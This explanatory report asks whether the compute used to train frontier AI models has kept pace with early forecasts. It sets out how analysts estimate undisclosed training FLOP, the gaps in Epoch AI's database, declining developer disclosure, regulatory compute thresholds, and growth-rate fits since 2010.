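# Has the compute used to train frontier AI models kept pace with early forecasts?

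## What is training compute, and why do forecasters track it?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A large model has so many weights, and repeats this step so many times, that training it takes thousands of specialised chips several months. Since 2018, researchers have estimated the training compute of the largest models, fitted trends to the estimates and projected them forward. Many forecasts of AI progress rely on these projections, and some regulations use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover.

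### Units and reference points

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of AI models, and its *Estimation* gives the rules for counting FLOP. Under these rules, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, and an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people also use "compute" to mean the speed of a processor or the chips themselves.

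Older papers report training compute in petaflop/s-days, as do a few recent ones, such as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026). One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Most papers now use plain FLOP, written in a shorthand where 3e23 means 3 × 10^23.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2e25, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, and Epoch based its estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch therefore labels the estimate "Speculative", meaning the true value could plausibly be up to 30 times higher or lower. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 1e27 FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years.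 At that rate, a laptop would need about 9,000 years to train GPT-3 and about 600,000 to train GPT-4.

Training starts with pre-training, usually by far the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly text. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Developers seldom publish how compute is split between stages, but *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model trained with about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, does. Pre-training took 5.5e22 of the 5.7e22 FLOP in total, two intermediate stages on longer texts took about 1.4e21, and post-training took 3.6e20, or 0.6%. Post-training's share of chip-hours was larger, because generating text piece by piece leaves much of a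 chip idle.

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to improve models with much larger amounts of post-training. The resulting models, called reasoning models, work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

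Training compute normally means the compute used to pre-train and post-train one model, excluding earlier experiments and failed runs. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. But the usual count for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system, does include the simulated games that supplied its training data, and those games account for most of its total. This is one reason analysts sometimes exclude AlphaGo Zero from a trend as an outlier.

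Growth figures for "frontier" models depend on how the term is defined. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, covers the five largest language models instead. The Epoch AI database also has a wider class, "notable" models, which includes any system that is highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best of its day on a recognised test. Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew 4.1x a year among notable models and 5.3x a year among the top ten, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 36 over fourteen years. Policy documents often use "frontier" to mean the most capable models rather than those trained with the most compute.

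### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some authors state growth as a doubling time and others as a factor per year. If compute doubles every *d* months, it multiplies each year by

$$g = 2^{12/d}$$

The best-known doubling time comes from *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later papers cite as *AI and Compute*. It put the doubling time for compute in large training runs since 2012 at 3.4 months. OpenAI calculated that compute had risen more than 300,000-fold over that period, whereas doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a 7-fold increase. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) split a larger sample in two. They found that compute doubled every 5.7 months among ordinary models and every 9.9 months among a small group of very large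 models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over five years | Trend with this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000 | OpenAI: large runs, 2012 to 2018 |
| 5.2 months | 5x | about 3,000 | Epoch AI: frontier language models since 2020 |
| 5.7 months | 4.3x | about 1,500 | Sevilla and colleagues: regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 |
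| 9.9 months | 2.3x | about 67 | Sevilla and colleagues: large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 |
| 24 months | 1.4x | about 6 | Moore's law |

Doubling times make it hard to see how far these rates diverge. Two forecasters who start from the same model, one assuming growth of 11.5x a year and the other 5x, disagree by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 70 after five. OpenAI rounded its own trend to roughly 10x a year, which gives 100,000x over five years, half of what the 3.4-month doubling time implies. Statistical uncertainty compounds in the same way. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year around its 5x rate, which becomes about 1,000x to 7,800x over five years.

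A gap in compute can also be converted into a gap in time. If compute grows 5x a year, a forecast that misses by a factor of two is only about five months early or late. Taken at face value, the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply that compute grew 67-fold in 34 months, or about 4.5x a year. But the GPT-4 estimate has a 30-fold margin in either direction, equal to about two years of growth, so a growth rate based on GPT-4 alone deserves little trust.

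### Why forecasters chose compute

In 2018 OpenAI named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Nobody had a good way to track the first two, but compute was "unusually quantifiable". Researchers can often work out how much compute a model's training used from a published description of the model, or from the number of chips and how many days they ran.

Compute is easy to count, and it also helps predict how well a model will perform. Researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to many training runs, and use it to predict a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. Within a family of similar models, error falls smoothly as compute rises, so a developer can estimate how well a much larger run will perform before paying for it. Forecasters could likewise project budgets, convert them to FLOP and estimate the improvement.

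The compute used in a training run equals the dollars spent on it times the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been growing 3.5x a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2x, close to the 5x annual growth in compute that Epoch measures directly, although the figures don't cover exactly the same periods. A forecaster who thinks companies will soon limit their spending, or that chips will improve faster, can adjust that factor without changing the other.

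How much weight compute deserves is debatable. In 2024 Epoch AI called it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to greater scale. OpenAI was more guarded in its post, noting that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms and listing important results that had needed very little. One of these, the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Its training run took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8e18 FLOP, roughly 1/40,000 of what GPT-3 later used. Compute trends would not have shown that the paper was important. But the transformer made it worthwhile to use far more compute afterwards, and this may be the fairest description of how algorithms and compute relate.

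### The largest run, the best model and the company total

People discussing whether AI is still "scaling" often conflate the compute used for the largest training run, the compute used to train the best-performing model, and a company's total compute use. One of these can rise while another falls in the same year.

Most long-range trends track the largest training run. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5e26 FLOP.

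The best model is not always the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods gave better returns than more pre-training, and OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had no time to apply them to a model of GPT-4.5's size. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its smaller rivals. In 2018, OpenAI chose compute per model as its measure because it expected that number to track the power of the best models most closely. Since people usually care about how powerful the best models are, a series of record training runs is a good guide only as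 long as those runs also produce the best models.

A company's total training compute is far larger than that of any one run. Before the final run, companies also use compute for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. They estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Three companies make a small sample, but final runs took a minority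 of spending at all of them, despite a more than twentyfold difference in budgets.

The training compute of OpenAI's flagship model probably fell with GPT-5 in 2025, even though the company's total spending on research and development compute rose that year. Epoch estimates that this spending grew from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to about 9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. Serving finished models to customers takes chips too. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, but these sales reflect all of these uses, so they are a poor guide to how large any single training run will be.

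### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Reaching a given level of performance takes less training compute in 2026 than it did in 2020, because researchers have found better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. The field calls this algorithmic progress. For example, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the reasoning methods of late 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would then need $20 million and $2 million. The saving depends on the test, and Epoch offers its estimate only as an order of magnitude.

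Forecasters use effective compute to put gains from more computing and gains from better methods on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference year. If methods have become ten times more efficient since that year, a run of 2e25 FLOP counts as 2e26 of effective compute. This is useful because one developer can use better methods to match the performance another gets from more chips. However, effective compute is much less certain than a FLOP count. Chips, electricity use and invoices provide evidence of how much computing was done, while the algorithmic multiplier comes only from comparing the performance of older and newer models, and it varies with the test used. Forecasts of effective compute and training compute are not interchangeable, because effective compute can keep growing while training compute stays flat.

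### Which forecast, against which series

Whether compute has "kept pace" therefore depends on the forecast and on which models are counted. The earliest projections extended a past growth rate, which depended on the sample. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so it is best tested against the record-setting runs after 2018. The slower rate found by Sevilla and colleagues describes only the largest models, which they separated from the rest using a rule they called open to other interpretations. Later forecasters started from budgets and hardware prices, so they could be right about dollar figures but wrong about FLOP, or the reverse. In 2024 Epoch recommended a baseline of 4x to 5x a year for future compute growth in both notable and frontier models. None of these projections concerned the best-performing model as such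 or a company's total compute use, so a shortfall in either would not by itself refute them. They have to be tested against the largest training runs that developers carried out, and developers have published no compute figures for most of those runs since GPT-4.

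## How is a training run's compute estimated when the developer does not publish it?

The method depends on what the developer has disclosed. If analysts know a model's size and how much text it was trained on, they can calculate how many operations the training took. If they know only which chips the developer used and for how long, they can work out how many operations those chips probably performed. For many models released since GPT-4, neither kind of information is public, so analysts rely on a remark about cost or on the model's test results.

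### Counting the operations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies nearly every parameter (an adjustable number, in most cases a weight) by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, treats this backward pass as two calculations, each about as long as the forward one, and so multiplies the forward cost by three. The total is six FLOP per parameter per token:

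$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. If the developer trains the model on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

The formula works unchanged for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so *N* should include only the parameters active for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1e25, which is 31 times too high. By the same method, Qwen3-8B, a dense model with only 8 billion parameters, took more compute than Trinity Large (1.7e24 FLOP) because its developer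 trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others in the passage. The GPT-3 paper ignored it because it typically accounted for less than 10% of the compute in the models concerned, but its share grows as passages get longer. NVIDIA publishes a fuller formula for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which gives a result 9% above the six-FLOP rule for passages of 8,192 tokens and 2.3 times the rule for passages of 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used to train the model. Meta used about 800 billion tokens in the stage that lengthened the passages. Even if every passage in that stage had been at the maximum length, attention would have added only about 7% to the compute for the whole run. The six-FLOP rule is much less reliable for a model trained mostly on long passages than for one trained mostly on short ones.

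An analyst with a full description of the network can instead add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the original 2017 transformer and gets 7.0e18 FLOP, about 10% lower than OpenAI's estimate for the same model. Errors of this size hardly matter when compute grows several-fold every year.

### Working from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved:

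$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip when Meta trained Llama 3.1, can do 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format is off by a factor of two. The error can be larger for some older chips. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch estimates that these missing details could change the compute estimate fourfold.

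Analysts may have to assume much of what they need for an estimate, as Epoch did for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed only that training had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, because a large company was training the model in 2020. It also assumed 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, since hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilisation.

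### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough information for both calculations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The operation count is

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

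This matches the figure in Meta's report, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the match confirms little.

The chip-hours offer a more independent check. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces Meta's model card, the data sheet released with the model, which gives 30.84 million H100-hours. That is equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. Meta measured utilisation of 38% to 43% at different stages, and 41% in its main setup with 16,384 chips. The hardware estimate is then

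$$(3.084 \times 10^{7} \times 3600) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.41 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{25}$$

which is 19% higher than the operation count.

Attention explains about half of the gap. Meta's utilisation figures must count attention, because utilisation fell only from 41% to 38% when passages grew from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. If Meta had left attention out, utilisation would have appeared to fall by more than half. Adding attention, as NVIDIA does, raises the operation count to 4.1e25.

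Lost time can account for the remaining difference. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days, most of them unplanned and caused by faulty hardware, and reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time was spent on useful training. If the chips lost 8% of their hours, the hardware estimate also comes to 4.1e25. The agreement may be partly luck, since the model card's total does not separate out any hours spent on post-training.

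| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8e25 |
| Operation count including attention, 8,192-token passages | 4.1e25 |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5e25 |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilisation, with 8% of hours lost | 4.1e25 |
| Chip-hours at 30% utilisation | 3.3e25 |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 5.5e25 |
| Chip-hours at 41% of the 8-bit peak (wrong format) | 9.0e25 |

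An outsider who knew the chip-hours and the number format but not the utilisation would have estimated between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25, which is good enough for most purposes. Estimates from chip-hours are less precise when nothing is known about efficiency. In NVIDIA's own test, 2,304 H100s trained the same network at 54% utilisation. At that utilisation, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 21 million chip-hours, 30% fewer than Meta used for the same computation.

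The hardware estimate can also be lower than the operation count. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its database fields, estimates the training compute of the earlier Llama 2 70B both ways. Chip-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation give 7.7e23 FLOP, and the operation count gives 8.4e23.

### Working from cost

When a developer discloses only what a run cost, an analyst can estimate the chip-hours by dividing that cost by the hourly price of a chip. Epoch estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP this way, using the model's reported training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider.

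If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP. A company that says its model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" could mean $20 million, which buys 1.4e25 FLOP, or $90 million, which buys 6.4e25. The price per hour is also uncertain, and the company's figure may or may not include experiments and failed runs.

Anthropic made almost exactly this remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. According to a note by the academic Ethan Mollick, relayed in Willison (2025), Anthropic contacted him after he published an article on the model. The company told him that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. The top of the range is nine times the bottom, a difference equal to about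 16 months of growth at 5x a year. Anthropic's statement does not narrow this range, which already ends at 1e26, but it makes a higher figure very unlikely.

### Working from test scores and related models

Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, so an analyst can also estimate a model's compute from its scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the undisclosed compute of a model from its score, and takes the median of the estimates across benchmarks.

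Epoch tested the method by estimating the compute of models for which it already had good figures, with those figures hidden. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, it gave 4.6e24 FLOP, more than four times the true figure of 1.0e24.

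The DeepSeek error arises whenever a model gets more performance out of each FLOP than the models used to fit the curve, because the method counts the extra performance as extra compute. Training methods improve every year, so estimates for newer models will tend to be too high unless the analyst keeps updating the comparison group. Epoch tried to limit this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how long they work on each question. Because the estimates are derived from benchmark scores, anyone studying how compute affects benchmark scores has to leave them out.

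Sometimes the only evidence is a comparison with another model. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP based on Epoch's own uncertain estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1e25 FLOP for the previous version, which performed worse, so Epoch assumed the new one had used at least as much and recorded 1e25.

Epoch used a longer chain of comparisons to estimate the compute for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP. It supposed that Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4, as the larger model, took more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps as much as GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok 3. From this, Epoch derived a range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP and recorded a value of 1.5e26. But the two models it used for comparison at the upper end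 are far apart, at 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 4.6e26 for Grok 3. Epoch labels the Opus 4 figure "Speculative".

### What Epoch AI's database contains

Most published trends in training compute rely on Epoch AI's database, so its gaps affect them all. Epoch's *Inclusion* sets out which models qualify. A model must have been trained, be reliably documented, and involve learning. Epoch also defines a narrower class of notable models. A model can qualify as notable by having over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is higher. Epoch's staff can also include a model they judge equally notable.

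*Records* covers 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable. Only 1,429, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Even fewer have the inputs for the hardware method. Epoch has the number of chips for 23% of the models, the length of the run for 15%, and utilisation, in the form it prefers, for 63 models.

Each entry has a confidence label, which Epoch defines as a 90% interval:

| Label | Margin either way | Equivalent at 5x growth a year | Typical evidence |
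|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 8 months | Published figure, or all inputs published |
| Likely | 10x | 17 months | One or more ambiguous inputs |
| Speculative | 31x | 26 months | Plausible ranges for unpublished inputs |

These margins are so coarse that Llama 3.1 405B, for which different methods give compute estimates within about 20% of each other, would get the same label as a model with a threefold uncertainty. Each label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can understate how well Epoch knows the compute. Epoch has used the 90% definition only since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so older copies of the data are not directly comparable with newer ones.

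Epoch's documentation is also inconsistent about which models the database marks as "frontier". *Records* defines them as the top five by training compute at release, and Epoch AI's *Overview* as the top ten.

The largest models are the least well documented. Epoch's list of models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch rates nine of its compute estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight entries have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included these because the developer had enough chips and the model performed too well for a smaller run to seem likely. It could not rule out that another 22 models also reached 1e25 FLOP. The list uses its own precision labels, and GPT-4 is labeled "Low-precision" rather than "Speculative".

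Models also have to be public to be included in the dataset. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that the largest models of any period probably become known, though often some time after training ends. Coverage of smaller models is less complete. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 1e23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for the dataset behind most of its trends. Epoch usually adds prominent releases within days, but lesser ones can take months, so the most recent part of any chart is incomplete.

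These gaps distort a trend in the largest runs less than a trend across all models, because missing small models matter little when tracking the largest runs. Random errors in individual estimates also partly cancel out over many years of data, but errors shared across estimates do not. If analysts estimate the compute of most recent frontier models from benchmarks, and that method overestimates compute for newer models, the trend will look steeper than it is. Missing a record run because the company never released the model would make the trend look flatter.

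### Where the counting is ambiguous

Even with full access to a developer's records, two analysts could reach different totals, because they have to decide what to count.

Epoch counts FLOP without adjusting for number precision. In NVIDIA's tests on 576 H100s, the Llama 3.1 network took 98 days to process a trillion tokens with 16-bit numbers and 62 days with 8-bit numbers. Both runs used the same number of FLOP. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore do about 1.6 times as many FLOP with the same chips in the same time, so some growth in compute may come from less precise arithmetic.

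The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model generates much of its own training material. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another six. An analyst who applies the usual formula to the training tokens will therefore miss the compute used to generate them, a quarter of the total. The omission is much larger if the developer discards most of what the model generates. In Llama 3's post-training, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and a second model picked the best. If the answers are all equally long, generating them takes 3 to 10 times as much compute as training on the one that is kept. Developers rarely publish how many answers they generated, so outsiders cannot count the operations in a large reinforcement learning run. The hardware method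 is also harder to apply because chip utilisation is low during text generation. Only 260 models in Epoch's data have a compute figure for fine-tuning, Epoch's term for later training on an existing model.

Synthetic data raises a similar question when one model writes training text for another. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter model generated examples for an 8-billion-parameter one, and it counts the compute used both to generate the examples and to train on them. Under the usual rules, each token takes 140 billion FLOP to generate and 48 billion to train on, so the total is almost four times the compute of training the smaller model alone. Meta likewise used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models, but an estimate from their parameter and token counts would leave out the larger model's contribution.

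Developers also reuse one pre-trained model, called a base model, for several releases. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3. Epoch includes the base model's compute in a derived model's total, which is reasonable for a single model. But adding R1's total to V3's counts the same pre-training twice, and a chart that plots both shows two large runs when there was only one. Epoch therefore counts the pair as one model when it projects how many models will pass a given threshold. If more progress comes from post-training, more releases will share a base model, and a new model name will be weaker evidence that its developer carried out a new large run.

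### What developers disclose

Meta was unusually open about Llama 3.1. But according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, it published no technical report for the next generation, Llama 4. Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 late, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. Even without a technical report, Epoch made a preliminary estimate of 5.2e25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth from its parameter count and dataset size while the model was still in training.

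*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a survey that scores AI developers out of 100, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The drop somewhat overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition added criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the cases of Meta and Google suggest that disclosure did get worse.

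Openness also varies with a company's customers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing how their models were built ("upstream" disclosure) as the nine that serve consumers or both markets. The companies with the largest training runs are mostly in the second group, so compute estimates are weakest for the models that matter most in testing forecasts.

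### What the law requires

Regulation could in principle supply the missing figures, since some laws apply only above a compute threshold and developers have to know whether their models exceed it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and provide it if the Commission's AI Office asks. The Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The Commission has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require it to publish their compute.

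California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 1e26 operations. That total includes the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model. A company near the threshold has to calculate its total to find out whether the law covers it, but SB 53 does not require it to file the result.

There is little sign that these laws have given outsiders new figures. In documentation updated in June 2026, Epoch AI says it finds models through papers, company releases, benchmarks and news coverage, and does not mention regulatory filings. Epoch AI would have good reason to use filed figures if they were public.

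Outside estimates are often too imprecise to replace such filings. Epoch's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits almost exactly between the European and Californian thresholds, so the model was probably above the first and below the second. Its range for Claude Opus 4 includes values above and below the Californian threshold of 1e26, and there isn't enough public information to determine whether the model crossed it.

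## How fast has training compute grown since 2010?

Despite gaps in the data, analysts who fit trends to training compute since 2010 mostly find that it grew 4x to 5x a year. Estimates for the largest models range from about 2x to 7x a year, depending on the years covered, the definition of "largest" and whether the analyst includes two Go-playing programs from 2017.

### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and divided the growth of training compute into three eras. In the Pre Deep Learning Era, which lasted until about 2010, compute grew 1.5x a year, close to the pace of Moore's law. In the Deep Learning Era, when researchers took up neural networks with many layers, growth rose to about 4.4x a year. The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015, when large companies started to train a few models, such as AlphaGo, with far more compute than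 the rest of the field used.

The shift to faster growth around 2010 is well supported, although compute didn't jump in any particular year. The faster rate hardly depends on the start year chosen, since starting the fit in 2012 instead of 2010 gives 4.3x.

The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is weaker. The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by intuition, then justified the choice with a rule that a model's compute had to be well above the average for models from around the same time. This left only 16 models, whose compute grew 2.3x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.6x to 2.9x. A fit to 19 models gave 2.2x, with a lower bound of 1.4x. The researchers warned that the apparent slowdown could be noise, and among record-setting models alone, growth was as fast after September 2015 as before. The division was also unlikely to last, because the gap between large-scale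 and ordinary models on the fitted lines shrank from about 1,000-fold in 2016 to 30-fold in early 2022. Epoch AI has since dropped this definition and now calls any model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP "large-scale".

### Epoch's 2024 re-analysis

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It fitted separate trends to several groups:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth a year | 90% interval |
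|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top ten at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | from 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Top ten, with both AlphaGo models | from 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

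Language models grew at the 9.5x rate mostly because they were catching up with larger models in other domains. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8e19 FLOP, while an image model released a month earlier used 8.7e21, almost 500 times as much. By mid-2020, GPT-3 held the overall record. Once language models were the largest models, they could no longer grow faster than the frontier, and Epoch found that growth in the ten largest slowed at about that time. Extrapolating the earlier rate from 2020 would have badly overestimated the compute used in later runs.

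Epoch also fitted trends to the largest models of individual companies. OpenAI's grew 5.3x a year, Google DeepMind's 4.9x and Meta's 7.1x, but the interval for OpenAI ran from 2.5x to 10.2x. Counting only OpenAI's flagship GPT models gave 10.9x a year, and the interval was even wider, at 4x to 63x, because there were only five of them. Estimates for short periods are also imprecise. Growth among all notable models between February 2022 and May 2024 was 4.4x a year, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x was too wide to detect even a large change in pace.

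### Did growth slow around 2018?

Epoch compared four trend shapes on a logarithmic chart to find out whether the growth rate had changed: a straight line, which represents steady exponential growth; two straight segments that meet at a break point; two segments with a jump between them; and a hyperbolic curve, which keeps getting steeper.

A more flexible shape always fits at least a little better, so Epoch scored each shape with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better and every extra adjustable number adds a penalty. Epoch chose the break date that gave the lowest score while leaving at least ten models on each side. It then repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the models to see how often the same shape scored best.

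For notable models as a whole, the straight line scored best, although two joined segments beat it in 42% of the resamples. For the ten largest models, both shapes with a break beat the straight line in every resample:

| Shape of trend, top ten models | BIC without AlphaGo | Latest growth | BIC with AlphaGo | Latest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 222 | 5.3x | 239 | 5.3x |
| Two segments that meet | 202 | 4.2x | 201 | 3.3x |
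| Two segments with a jump | 203 | 4.8x | 195 | 4.4x |
| Hyperbolic curve | 262 | n/a | 276 | n/a |

Scores are comparable only within a column because the two columns use different data. Epoch prefers to summarize the trend as a slowdown to 4.2x that began in January 2018, with an interval for that date from October 2016 to August 2019.

The 3.3x figure is the least reliable of these rates because it depends on both including the AlphaGo models and forcing the two segments to meet. With AlphaGo included, a trend with a jump between the segments fits better and gives recent growth of 4.4x. Under that trend, the frontier dropped to a lower level around 2018 and then kept growing quickly.

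The slowdown is less certain than the BIC scores suggest. Epoch also ran a cross-validation test, which fits the trend to nine-tenths of the models and measures how well it predicts the compute of the rest. Allowing for a break barely improved the predictions. Without the AlphaGo models, the average squared error was 0.53 for a straight line, 0.51 for two joined segments and 0.54 for two segments with a jump between them.

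Epoch suggests that before 2018 researchers ran experiments much smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch says it is not confident in this explanation.

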